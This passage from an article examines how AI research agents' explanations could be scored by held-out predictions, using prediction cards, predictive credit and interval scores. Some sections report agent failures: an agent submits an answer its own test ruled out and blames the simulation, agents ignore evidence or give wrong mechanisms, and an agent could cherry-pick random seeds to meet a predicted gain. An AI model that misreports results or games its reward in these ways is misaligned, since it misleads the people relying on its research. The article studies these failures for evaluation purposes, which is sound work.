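# Scoring scientific explanations by the testable predictions they make

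## Rewarding an explanation of why a method works

Scoring an explanation by its predictions is a proposed way to evaluate, and perhaps to train, AI systems that do scientific research. These systems mostly earn credit for results, such as a more accurate classifier or a faster program. Under the proposal, they would also earn credit for explaining why a result occurred, based on how well the explanation predicts the outcomes of experiments the system has not yet seen.

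### Research agents and outcome rewards

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. Many research agents work on machine learning itself, where experiments are programs and the whole process can run without a laboratory. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the agent writes and runs code to produce something, such as the weights of a trained model, that gets a high score from a task-specific reward function. The paper builds on an agent called AIRA-dojo, which keeps a tree of candidate programs. AIRA-dojo always modifies the program with the best validation score (the score on data kept out of training), and at the end it submits the highest-scoring program in the tree.

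An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the measured result. Tian and Yang (2026) used one in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* to train a small language model to write machine-learning scripts. Each script runs for a time t and receives a performance score r, such as how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The reward is r − ct, where c is an estimate of what a unit of computing time could have earned if used well, so a slower script needs a higher score to get the same reward. Both terms come from running the script, so adding an explanation of why it works would not change the reward, whether or not the explanation was correct. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes rewards in this line of work generally as coming from executing the agent's solution.

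Whether an agent understands its method starts to matter when the method has to work in a new setting. For many purposes it makes no difference, since someone who wants a better classifier gets one even if the agent found the method by chance on its two-hundredth attempt.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. They tried to raise a single score, which was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reached the best performance it was capable of. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more. That 0.97 was not a reliable guide to how well the agents' methods would work elsewhere. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks but 0.47 on coding tasks, and their second-best scored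 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. On a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the best method gave no statistically significant improvement, though Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea there and scored it in a simple way.

A later experiment was more favourable to outcome scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents raise benchmark scores on ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. For all ten, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. So a search driven by scores can find methods that generalize, but the researchers still had to run the extra tests to learn which ones did.

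An agent can also get a good result and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and found it in 4 of 20 episodes with one model and 3 of 8 with two others. The agents were looking for a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light in a simulated detector. Three of them computed the share of light arriving early within each event's own time span. At 10 metres this measure separated the particles well (0.92 for electrons against 0.69 for muons), and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper first burst. Their own data contradicted this explanation, because muons had the larger share of light over a fixed first nanosecond, which none of the three had computed. By 25 metres the original measure was 0.51 for both particles. Eulig argues that an agent with the wrong mechanism cannot predict where its claim stops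 working, and the proposal to score explanations by prediction would test whether it can.

### How agents treat their own evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning behind language models' answers. They tested three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) on tasks in eight domains, with more than 25,000 runs. In one domain, the agent identifies the ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents and watching what precipitates. In another, it works out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and in a third, it recovers the layout of a hidden resistor network. Each model ran in two scaffolds, which are the programs that prompt the model and pass on its requests to use tools. The choice of model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance, and the choice of scaffold accounted for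 1.5 per cent.

To study the reasoning itself, the team turned 626 transcripts, or traces, into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment, and linked them where the text supported it, such as when a test addressed a hypothesis or evidence contradicted one. Failures of reasoning then appear as patterns in the graph. For example, evidence counts as ignored if the agent collected it but never used it in a later judgement or hypothesis. When evidence against one hypothesis leads to a new one, that counts as a revision driven by refutation.

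Agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces and revised their ideas after a refutation in 26 per cent. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as a sign that outcome metrics miss failures of reasoning. That seems right, but the figures are easy to misread. The 68 per cent is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, so an agent that runs thirty tests and forgets about one of them counts towards that figure. The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea, so it is not the rate at which agents change their minds when refuted.

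The results for single models show why this matters.

| Share of traces containing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revision after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No revised hypothesis at all | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three, ignored evidence in more traces than the other two, and also revised its beliefs in more. It also made the most tool calls, which probably explains some of the ignored evidence, since an agent that gathers more evidence has more to leave unused.

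Single traces are harder to explain away. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester, simulated its spectrum, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and blamed the mismatch on the simulation.

One of the models under test also labelled the traces, which could bias the results. Three experts checked 25 of the traces and agreed with the model's labels 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another (92.6 per cent). This is only partly reassuring, because the experts marked nearly every label correct, which lowers the standard chance-corrected measure of agreement to 0.07. The team relies instead on an adjusted version, which is 0.85. The agents were also basic, with 20 to 40 model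 calls per task, and newer models have since overtaken all three that were tested, so the percentages may be quite different for current systems.

Ríos-García and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks give a correct answer the same score whether the agent looked it up or reached it by testing hypotheses. This criticism does not depend on the percentages. They propose making the reasoning a training target by scoring the steps the agent took. Another remedy is to score the finished explanation, instead of the steps, by what it predicts about future experiments. A grader can then check the predictions against the experimental results without having to recognise good reasoning.

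### The scheme in four steps

In this scheme, an explanation is a statement, in words, equations or code, of why a change to a method affects its result. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the scheme in *Predictive Credit*. They give the example of stronger regularisation. Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples, and a rationale for using more of it can predict how the gap between performance on those examples and on new ones will change. They note that a high final score evaluates the search that found the method but does not show what the explanation contributed.

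Many of the predictions concern ablations, which are experiments that remove or switch off one part of a method to see what changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models by reinforcement learning, includes two simple examples. When the reward was stripped of every auxiliary term and measured only answer accuracy, training collapsed and the model called its tools over and over. This suggests that the auxiliary terms keep training stable. When the terms were kept but no longer depended on a correct answer, training did not collapse but did worse than with the original reward, which suggests that tying the terms to correctness improves the quality of training.

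Research agents already run ablations to decide what to do next. *EvoCast* (2026) describes an agent that designs forecasting models and begins by disabling parts of an existing model. If the score clearly improves without a part, the agent marks that part for replacement. The scheme instead uses an ablation to test an explanation, so the ablation must be a held-out experiment, meaning that the explanation's author does not know the result when the prediction is fixed. Someone else may have already run it.

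The scheme then has four steps:

1. The agent states an explanation of why its method works.
2. The agent, or a forecaster (a model or person who reads the explanation and predicts an experiment's result), draws predictions from it and fixes them, so that nobody can adjust them later.
3. Someone runs the experiments. They may be ablations, trials of the method in a new setting, or trials in conditions where the explanation implies that the method should fail.
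4. A scoring rule compares the predictions with the results. The score serves as a grade for the explanation or, in training, as part of the agent's reward.

Some working systems already do parts of this. The agents that Chen and colleagues built must write a "mini-paper" on each method before training begins, explaining its motivation and mechanism. The system freezes the text before there are any results, so that the agent cannot rationalise afterwards, and a monitor rejects the method if the code does something materially different from what the paper describes. But the leaderboard ranks methods by benchmark score, so an agent is not penalised for giving the wrong reason, provided its mini-paper describes the code correctly. Ning and colleagues go further by freezing numerical forecasts before opening the results, and comparing forecasts made with and without the explanation.

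An invented example shows what the fourth step can reward. Two agents find the same regularisation trick, which raises an image classifier's test accuracy by 1.2 points, so an outcome reward treats them alike. Asked to explain the result, the first agent writes "it adds about 1.2 points". The second writes that the trick reduces overfitting, the tendency of a model to learn accidents of its training data that do not hold for new data. The gain should therefore shrink with more training data and vanish in a model that underfits, meaning one too limited to fit even its training data.

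Two held-out experiments can test both agents, one with four times the training data and one with an underfitting model. Read at face value, the first agent's statement implies a gain of 1.2 points in both. The second agent predicts gains of 0.5 and 0. Its explanation implies that the first gain should be smaller than 1.2, but the exact figure is a guess. If the measured gains are 0.4 and 0.1, the first agent is off by 0.8 and 1.1 points, and the second is off by 0.1 each time.

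The agents' scores depend heavily on which experiments someone chooses to run. If they had only repeated the original experiment with a new random seed, "about 1.2 points" would have been an excellent prediction, and the overfitting explanation would have added nothing. If the gain had stayed at 1.2 points everywhere, the first agent would have won and deserved to, because that result would have been strong evidence against the second agent's explanation.

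A third agent has read the results of several hundred papers on regularisation. It knows that gains of this kind usually fall by more than half when the data quadruple and disappear in models that underfit, but it has no view about why. It predicts 0.5 and 0 and gets the same score as the second agent. Either explaining well amounts in practice to predicting this well, and the third agent lacks nothing that matters, or an agent can predict this well without explaining anything, and the score rewards curve fitting put into words.

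## Turning an explanation into predictions fixed in advance

Before anyone can score the explanation "the trick reduces overfitting", someone has to turn it into claims definite enough to be wrong. Otherwise, a cautious agent could retest the trick with more training data and count almost any gain below the original 1.2 points as a success.

### The prediction card

Ning and colleagues do this with a form they call a prediction card. A card has six slots and is complete only if every slot holds a claim. The table below shows a card filled in for the invented regularisation trick and the experiment with four times as much training data.

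| Slot | What the author commits to | Entry for the regularisation trick |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether the measured result will rise or fall | Test accuracy rises |
| Size or interval | How large the change will be | By 0.3 to 0.7 points |
| Intermediate observable | Something else that should change along the way | The gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones narrows |
| Benefit regime | The conditions in which the change should help | Models large enough to fit nearly all their training images |
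| Falsifier | A result that would count against the explanation | Accuracy rises but the gap does not narrow |
| Counterfactual | What would happen in a different experiment | In a model that underfits, the gain is about zero |

An agent whose whole explanation is "it adds about 1.2 points" could fill in the direction and the size but not the intermediate observable, because its explanation contains no steps between the trick and the result.

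Agents rarely make predictions this complete unless asked. In the team's study of small synthetic learning problems, an agent wrote 60 proposals in its usual way, and none contained everything on the card. Fifty-two gave a direction and 36 named an intermediate observable, but only one gave a size. When the researchers gave the agent the card as a form in another 60 cases, it completed 59.

A second study used 24 prediction tasks from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. This time the agent wrote free-text notes, sometimes with a request for testable commitments and sometimes without. A separate step then extracted the six items from each note. It could fill in an item only by quoting the note, so it could not add claims the agent had not made.

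| Notes (out of 144) containing | Without a request | With a request |
|---|---|---|
| A direction | 62 | 60 |
| A size or interval | 8 | 31 |
| An intermediate observable | 61 | 45 |
| A benefit regime | 49 | 45 |
| A falsifier | 27 | 46 |
| A counterfactual | 58 | 47 |
| All six | 1 | 20 |

The extraction step probably caused some of the empty slots that seem to come from the request. It returned valid output for 118 of the ordinary notes but only 87 of the others, and every failure counted as an empty card. Even among those 87, fewer than a quarter were complete, so the near-perfect rate in the synthetic study is probably due in large part to the form, though the model also used a higher effort setting there.

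In both studies, agents left out the size more often than any other item when nobody asked for it. A predicted direction is of little use without a size, because agents propose changes they expect to help. In the synthetic study, 109 of the 111 stated directions were improvements. Sixty-five of the 111 were correct, one more than the agent would have got by predicting improvement every time.

Filling in the whole card did not improve the claims much. The agent's 80 per cent prediction intervals contained the result in 33 of 59 cases. In 30 cases the researchers also ran a follow-up experiment, for which the agent had predicted whether the effect would strengthen, weaken, reverse or stay the same. It was right in 11 of them. Always predicting "the same" would also have been right in 11, but the agent never predicted it.

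The card does make a wrong explanation visible. The team's third study concerned models that predict whether molecules are active in toxicity tests. In two cases that differed only in their random seed, the agent had to explain the same change, a switch to describing each molecule by larger fragments. One card predicted that the model's ranking score would fall by 0.010, because different fragments would end up sharing the same code. The other predicted a rise of 0.012, because larger fragments capture more of the structure around aromatic rings. The score fell in both cases, by 0.020 and 0.010 respectively. Both rationales sound sensible, so a reader who saw only the prose would have had trouble choosing between them.

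### Who draws the predictions

The agent that wrote the explanation can fill in the card knowing what it meant, but it can also draw on knowledge that is not in the explanation. Suppose it noticed during development that the gain fell from 1.2 to 0.9 points when it doubled the data. It can extend that trend to four times the data, predict a gain of about 0.6 points, and present the number as a consequence of the overfitting explanation. This can hide the fact that the explanation contributed nothing to the prediction, which would have been just as good with any other explanation attached.

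An independent forecaster reads only the explanation and a description of the planned experiment, so it cannot draw on any experience the author left out of the text. However, a capable language model with background knowledge of how such gains usually behave could predict well even from an empty or mistaken explanation, and a poor forecaster could make a good explanation look useless. To address this, Ning and colleagues have the same forecaster predict with and without the explanation. They could not confirm that the agents' own explanations made its forecasts more accurate. Another problem is that the author can include the answer in the explanation. If the text ends with "expect about 0.5 points", the forecaster can copy the number and ignore the mechanism.

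An explanation written as code or equations gives the same prediction no matter who runs it, so its author can't rely on vague wording. The overfitting account might become a one-line rule that the gain is one tenth of the gap between training and test accuracy. If the gap was 12 points in the original experiment, the rule gives the observed gain of 1.2 points, and if the gap is 5 points with four times the data, it gives 0.5. EvoSCM, a system that revises explicit causal models, also fixes its hypotheses' predictions before it receives experimental feedback.

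Code may still not show where its numbers came from. The "one tenth" might follow from a theory of how the trick works, or the agent might have tuned it to earlier runs. A program that stored a table of past results and interpolated between them would run just as well. If the agent adds the comment "this works by reducing overfitting", the comment plays no part in the calculation, so a successful prediction is no evidence for it.

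### The assumptions behind a prediction

A prediction also depends on assumptions outside the explanation, no matter who derives it. To get from "reduces overfitting" to "0.3 to 0.7 points", the author has to assume that the extra images are not near-copies of the old ones, that the strength of the trick still suits the larger dataset, that the code has no bugs, and that results vary little from one random seed to the next.

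Philosophers call such premises auxiliary hypotheses. In *State of the field*, a survey of why prediction matters in science, Douglas and Magnus (2013) place them in a framework that a theory needs before it yields definite predictions. Much of this framework goes unstated because it is obvious. For example, physicists assume that the day of the week doesn't affect an experiment.

Now suppose the trick adds 1.2 points again, despite the extra data. The explanation may be wrong, or the new images may be near-copies. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1904–5, in what Gillies calls the Duhem thesis. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only the whole group of hypotheses used to make the prediction. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem gave no rule for choosing what to abandon. According to Ivanova's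 study of his holism, he thought scientists would ultimately rely on intuition.

This leaves a lot of room for excuses. In the last section, an agent submitted an isopropyl ester as its answer after its own test had ruled it out, and blamed the simulation. Simulations are sometimes wrong, so the excuse could in principle have been valid.

The intermediate observable on the card can help identify why the prediction failed. The researchers would train the classifier on the larger dataset without the trick and check the gap between its training and test accuracy. If the gap is as wide as before, the extra data did not reduce overfitting, and the experiment has hardly tested the explanation. If the gap has narrowed and the trick still adds 1.2 points, the result is strong evidence against the overfitting explanation. Averaging the score over many experiments also helps if different assumptions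 fail in different experiments, but it doesn't correct for a bug that affects all of them.

### Why the predictions come first

An agent that already knows a result can choose assumptions that fit it. This is called accommodation, as opposed to prediction, which concerns data that played no part in building the hypothesis. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether data support a hypothesis less if it was built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that in the nineteenth century William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not do so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

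Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem to overfitting, which can happen to theories as well as classifiers. Measurements contain noise, so even a true theory will not fit them perfectly, and someone who adjusts a theory until it fits perfectly has built the noise into it.

Their example has two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all of it before she proposes anything. Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust depends on what else is known. If both propose the same theory, it makes no difference who predicted what. Nor does it matter if an outsider can check directly for overfitting, for which Hitchcock and Sober use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It estimates how well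 a family of curves will predict new data:

estimated predictive accuracy = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term raises the score for a closer fit, and the second lowers it by one for each parameter. Suppose a straight line with two parameters has a log probability of −20, and a wavy curve with eight has −17. The curve fits better but scores −25, compared with −22 for the line, so the line will probably predict new data better.

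Penny's success is informative when the outsider does not know the theories or how the scientists built them, because she would probably have predicted the rest of the data badly if she had overfitted the first part. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing in it guards against overfitting. In one of their examples, which Douglas and Magnus repeat, a woman legitimately accommodates her data when she measures her desk at about 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

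Douglas and Magnus point out that scientists have no formula like Akaike's for explanatory theories, partly because they often cannot count the adjustable parameters. For example, the explanation "reduces overfitting, unless the data are noisy or the model is already well regularised" clearly leaves more room for adjustment than "reduces overfitting", but nobody can say how many adjustable parameters either one has. Successful prediction is therefore one of the few available signs that an author has not tuned an explanation to results they already had.

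The risk grows with the number of results the author can search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many kinds of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. A research agent with several hundred logged runs can also find chance patterns and write a plausible mechanism for each.

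The main objection is that making a prediction before seeing the result does not strengthen the evidence for an explanation. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He thought a lucky guess gains nothing from having come before the evidence. Hypotheses proposed in advance tend to be better because people usually have some other reason to believe them, and that reason provides the extra support. On this view, if two agents write the same explanation word for word, and only one has seen the result, the result supports both equally.

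Keynes seems to be right about this. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that philosophers have widely criticised the idea that prediction is better in itself, because it gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis arose. Most hold the weaker view that successful prediction is a sign of some other merit, such as the absence of overfitting. The scoring scheme needs only this weaker view. A grader usually cannot see how an agent arrived at its explanation, but a card fixed before the experiment at least ensures that the agent did not work backwards from that experiment's result.

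Even this is less secure with a language model than with a person. Philosophers now mostly define prediction by whether the author used the data to build the theory, not by when the data appeared. As Dellsén recounts, astronomers knew about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, but many count it as a successful prediction because Einstein seems not to have used it in building the theory. Freezing a language model's card before the experiment doesn't prevent the model from using earlier data. If a paper in the training data reported a similar ablation, the model may have used that result without mentioning it.

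Dellsén also argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction. Someone who has already committed to a prediction has a motive to manipulate the data to match it, whereas data that existed before the hypothesis are less likely to have been manipulated to fit it. If a research agent's reward depends on a gain of 0.5 points and it also runs the test, it can try several random seeds and report the most favorable one. This is a good reason to have someone else run the held-out experiments.

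### An agent that had to predict

Making an agent predict its results might also make it better at research, as people often suppose it does for human scientists. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a system on this idea and then examined its parts. The language model GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find DNA motifs, the short patterns that mark where a protein binds. In each round it had to state a hypothesis, predict its next program's score as a numerical range, write the program, and compare the prediction with the result. Telling the model to follow the scientific method did not work, because it skipped the prediction or wrote its hypothesis after the fact. Smith therefore made it save the range to a file before it wrote any code.

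Five versions of the system kept this step, and their results fell inside the predicted range between 32 and 61 per cent of the time. Smith gives no confidence level for the ranges, so it is hard to say how often results should have fallen inside them. In four of the five versions, most of the misses fell below the range, which means that the model had predicted better results than its programs achieved. Its predictions did not improve over the course of a run. The agents that Ning and colleagues studied could also be optimistic. In the only pair of OpenML cards that both included a number, the agent predicted both times that stronger regularisation would help, and both results fell below the predicted range.

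Smith then compared the full system with a version that made no predictions. After 15 rounds, the full system averaged 0.794 on the test used during the search, and the version without predictions averaged 0.843. This difference of 0.049 is smaller than the roughly 0.063 that the comparison could reliably detect with ten runs per version. Smith had also removed a second step from the version without predictions, in which the model listed obstacles, so the difference might not come from the predictions. The safest reading is that dropping the predictions did no measurable harm.

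Another version still made predictions but no longer compared them with the results. Its predictions were the least accurate, with 32 per cent of scores inside the predicted range, yet its average score was 0.854. In this system at least, a version could raise its scores without forecasting them well.

This is one researcher's study of one model on one kind of problem, and the score it relies on is doubtful. In one run, the agent kept raising its score on the search test, but a program from late in the search did much worse on a separate benchmark of real genomic data than one from the middle (0.699 against 0.844). The best programs from the different versions scored similarly on that benchmark, and the full system produced the top one. Smith had also registered a prediction that removing parts could not help, so the finding that several reduced versions scored higher is exploratory.

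A single case is still enough to refute the idea that making an agent write down predictions automatically improves its research. The case is much weaker evidence about scoring explanations. The model in Smith's system was not rewarded for predicting an accurate range, and the range covered only the next program's total score, which the model could guess without explaining why the program should work. Smith doubts that grading the predictions from outside would have helped, and expects that it would only have given the agent a second number to optimise, but did not run that experiment.

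## Measuring what an explanation adds to a forecast

An explanation deserves credit for how much it reduces a forecaster's error on a held-out experiment. A small error alone is not enough, because a well-read forecaster may not need the explanation. In the invented example, the regularisation trick added 0.4 points with four times the training data. A well-read forecaster might predict 0.5 both before and after reading that the trick reduces overfitting. The error is 0.1 points both times, so the explanation deserves no credit.

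A forecaster who knows less might assume that the original gain will carry over and predict 1.2. After reading the explanation, the forecaster lowers the prediction to 0.5. The error falls from 0.8 points to 0.1, and the explanation deserves credit for the 0.7-point reduction.

### Predictive credit

Ning and colleagues call this fall in error predictive credit. They have one forecaster predict the same experiment from three different prompts. One prompt contains only the description baseline, which is the facts about the starting model and the planned change. Another adds the agent's own explanation of that change. The last replaces the agent's explanation with a donor explanation, which the agent wrote for some other case. If R is the average error over many experiments, there are two gains to measure:

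gain over description = R(description alone) − R(own explanation)

gain over donor = R(donor explanation) − R(own explanation)

Positive values favour the agent's own explanation.

The comparison includes a donor explanation because almost any sensible text on the subject might improve the forecast. Suppose the less knowledgeable forecaster reads an explanation of a different trick, which mentions that overfitting matters less with more data, and predicts 0.6. The error is then 0.2 points, so the right explanation gains only 0.1 over the donor. Most of its 0.7-point improvement came from a general reminder that many other explanations could have included.

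Beating the donor isn't enough on its own either, because a donor can mislead the forecaster. If it raises the forecaster's error to 2.0 points, even an explanation with no content will easily beat it. An explanation of this particular case should show both gains.

An explanation's predictive credit also depends on the forecaster. The same sentence about overfitting scored 0 points with the well-read forecaster and 0.7 with the other, so scores from different forecasters can't be compared directly.

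### Scoring an interval

The error in a single-number forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. A forecaster can express uncertainty by giving a range, but the scoring rule must then penalise both misses and width. If it penalises only misses, the best strategy is to give an extremely wide range, and if it penalises only width, the best strategy is to give a single point.

A proper scoring rule avoids such incentives. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use, S(P, Q) is the average score of a forecaster who reports P when the outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if

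S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes Q can't expect to score better by reporting anything other than Q. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward, so higher is better. Most later work treats it as a loss, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Ning and colleagues also treat it as a loss.

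Their forecaster gives an 80 per cent interval, a range from L to U that it expects to contain the result four times out of five. The interval score is

(U − L) + 10 × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Suppose that a change raises a model's score by 0.05.

| Interval | Width | Distance of the miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
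| −0.02 to 0.06 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The wide interval contains the outcome but receives four times the penalty of the narrow interval that also contains it. The narrow interval that misses the outcome receives a far larger penalty than either.

Because of the factor of ten, forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the 80 per cent interval they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the outcome lies above the upper limit. Raising the limit by 0.001 adds 0.001 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 0.01 whenever the outcome lies above the new limit, or by about 0.0015 on average. The forecaster should therefore keep raising the limit until the chance of an outcome above it has fallen to 10 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the interval with the lowest expected score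 leaves out 10 per cent on each side, as an 80 per cent interval should.

### From answers to simulated worlds

The idea of subtracting a baseline came from research on language models that explain their own answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had one model answer a question and explain its answer, while a second model, the simulator, tried to guess that answer. The simulator could guess correctly from the question alone, so they subtracted its accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it.

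The explanation might also give the answer away. One question asked what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard. The model chose "exhaustion", and explained that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. A simulator could pick the right option from that explanation without seeing the question.

Hase and colleagues therefore sorted the explanations by whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone. They computed the average gain in accuracy within each group and took the plain mean of the two:

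LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

The plain mean stops leaking explanations, the larger group, from outweighing the rest. Even explanations written by people leaked about 85 per cent of the time on one dataset and 97 per cent on the other.

Adjusting for leakage can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator guessed 92.3 per cent of answers correctly with one model's explanations and 90.1 per cent with explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7. Crowd workers' ratings would not have corrected the ranking, because they followed leakage more closely than the adjusted score.

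*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to scientific explanation. It uses ten simulated worlds built from existing scientific models, such as the growth of dugongs, the spread of a disease, the populations of predators and prey, and people's choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. A "scientist" agent performs ten experiments in one world, then explains its findings to a "novice" agent, which must predict new outcomes without having seen the experiments. The novice is always GPT-4o. A token limit keeps the explanation short, because Gandhi and colleagues hold that a good explanation is concise as well as predictive. The limit also makes it harder for the scientist to pass on its raw data.

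Each score gives the agent's error relative to a forecast of the average outcome, so a negative score means that the agent did better than that forecast. The novice did worse than the scientist, as one would expect if the explanation left out some of what the scientist had learned. Models with 32 billion parameters wrote more useful explanations than versions with 7 billion. The explanations worked well for dugong growth but poorly for people's moral judgements. Giving the scientist a tool for fitting statistical models did not reliably improve its predictions, partly because the scientist tended to choose models that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

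Comparing the novice with the scientist shows how much knowledge was lost in the explanation, but not how much the explanation added to what GPT-4o already knew about, say, how animals grow. Predictive credit measures this by comparing the novice's predictions with and without the explanation.

### Explanations by research agents

Ning and colleagues applied the whole scheme to 336 planned experiments. Each experiment made one change to a machine-learning method, and the forecaster had to predict how the method's score on held-out data would change. The experiments used synthetic learning problems (120), Tox21 toxicity tests (72), and OpenML datasets (144). DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the explanations and made the forecasts, two for each prompt. It wrote 132 explanations directly on prediction cards and the other 204 as ordinary text, which an extraction step sorted into the cards' slots.

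| Average error of the forecasts | Description alone | Own explanation | Donor explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problems (points of accuracy) | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| Tox21 (change in ranking score) | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| OpenML, extracted cards (change in skill) | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| OpenML, full notes (change in skill) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.082 |

None of these comparisons confirmed a gain from the agent's own explanation. On the synthetic problems, the estimated gain over description was 0.07 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.25. On OpenML, the extracted cards seemed to make forecasts worse, but the confidence interval for that effect also included zero.

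The extraction step left 78 of the 144 OpenML cards empty, so the forecaster got no information from more than half of them. The team therefore ran a later test, shown in the last row of the table, which gave the complete notes to DeepSeek V4 Flash, another model in the same family. They again detected no gain.

One result favoured the agent's own explanations over the donors. On the synthetic problems, the forecaster also predicted the change in log loss, a measure that penalises a classifier for being confident and wrong. Its error was 0.191 with the agent's own explanation and 0.241 with the donor, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The error with the description alone was 0.227, so the donors, which came from different kinds of change, probably made the forecasts worse. The agent's own explanation reduced the error by 0.036 compared with the description alone, but the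 interval for that reduction included zero.

The interval scores on the synthetic problems were clearly worse with explanations. The average width of the forecaster's accuracy intervals, which the score penalizes, doubled from 4.6 points to 9.4, while the share that contained the outcome rose only from 59 to 61 per cent. On Tox21, where the team had registered a test of whether the cards did harm, the interval score was slightly worse with them, but by less than the threshold set in advance.

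### Agreement without accuracy

The cards' one clear effect on Tox21 was to make repeated forecasts agree more closely. Two forecasts from the same description differed by 0.0100 on average. The difference fell to 0.0036 with the agent's own card and to 0.0041 with a donor card, but the average error barely changed. Someone who checked only the forecaster's consistency would have wrongly concluded that the explanations helped a great deal.

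A likely reason is that a card contains numbers, and a forecaster that reads the same number twice will tend to stay near it both times, whether or not it is right. In a later test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the team separated the cards' numbers from their text about mechanisms. The numbers alone were enough to bring the forecasts closer together, although this comparison was exploratory. Keeping the numbers but replacing the mechanism text with a donor's changed the error by less than 0.0005, and if anything reduced it. This suggests that the forecaster gained little from the mechanism text, which is the explanatory part of the card.

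On OpenML, the forecaster also predicted direction only about as well as a rule that always predicts an improvement, as did the agent's own claims in the last section. The forecaster was right in 63.2 per cent of cases from the description alone and in 61.8 per cent with the agent's cards. The rule would have been right in 62.5 per cent.

The forecaster's predictions of size were no better. Averaging the two forecasts made from each description gave an error of 0.0837 on OpenML, while predicting no change would have given 0.0834. Six of the 144 cases, all from a single dataset of Brazilian house prices, produced 37 per cent of the error. Without that dataset, the forecaster did slightly better than the no-change prediction, with an error of 0.055 against 0.059. The forecasts were not already accurate, so the explanations had plenty of room to improve them but did not.

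### Whether the test could detect a good explanation

A null result like this could mean that the forecaster ignores explanations. To test this, Ning and colleagues wrote explanations they knew to be true. They made 20 pairs of tasks, each with one task whose labels followed a linear rule and one whose labels followed a nonlinear rule. The planned change was to give the model squared terms as extra inputs, which raised accuracy by 11.4 points on average in the nonlinear tasks and lowered it by 1.1 in the linear ones. The description left out the measurement that would have shown which kind of task it was. A true note identified the kind of rule that had generated the labels, without giving any results, and a false note described the rule of the other task in the pair.

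| Forecaster's prompt | Average error (points) | Difference between repeated forecasts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 6.39 | 0.77 |
| Description and true note | 3.80 | 1.28 |
| Description and false note | 8.15 | 0.67 |

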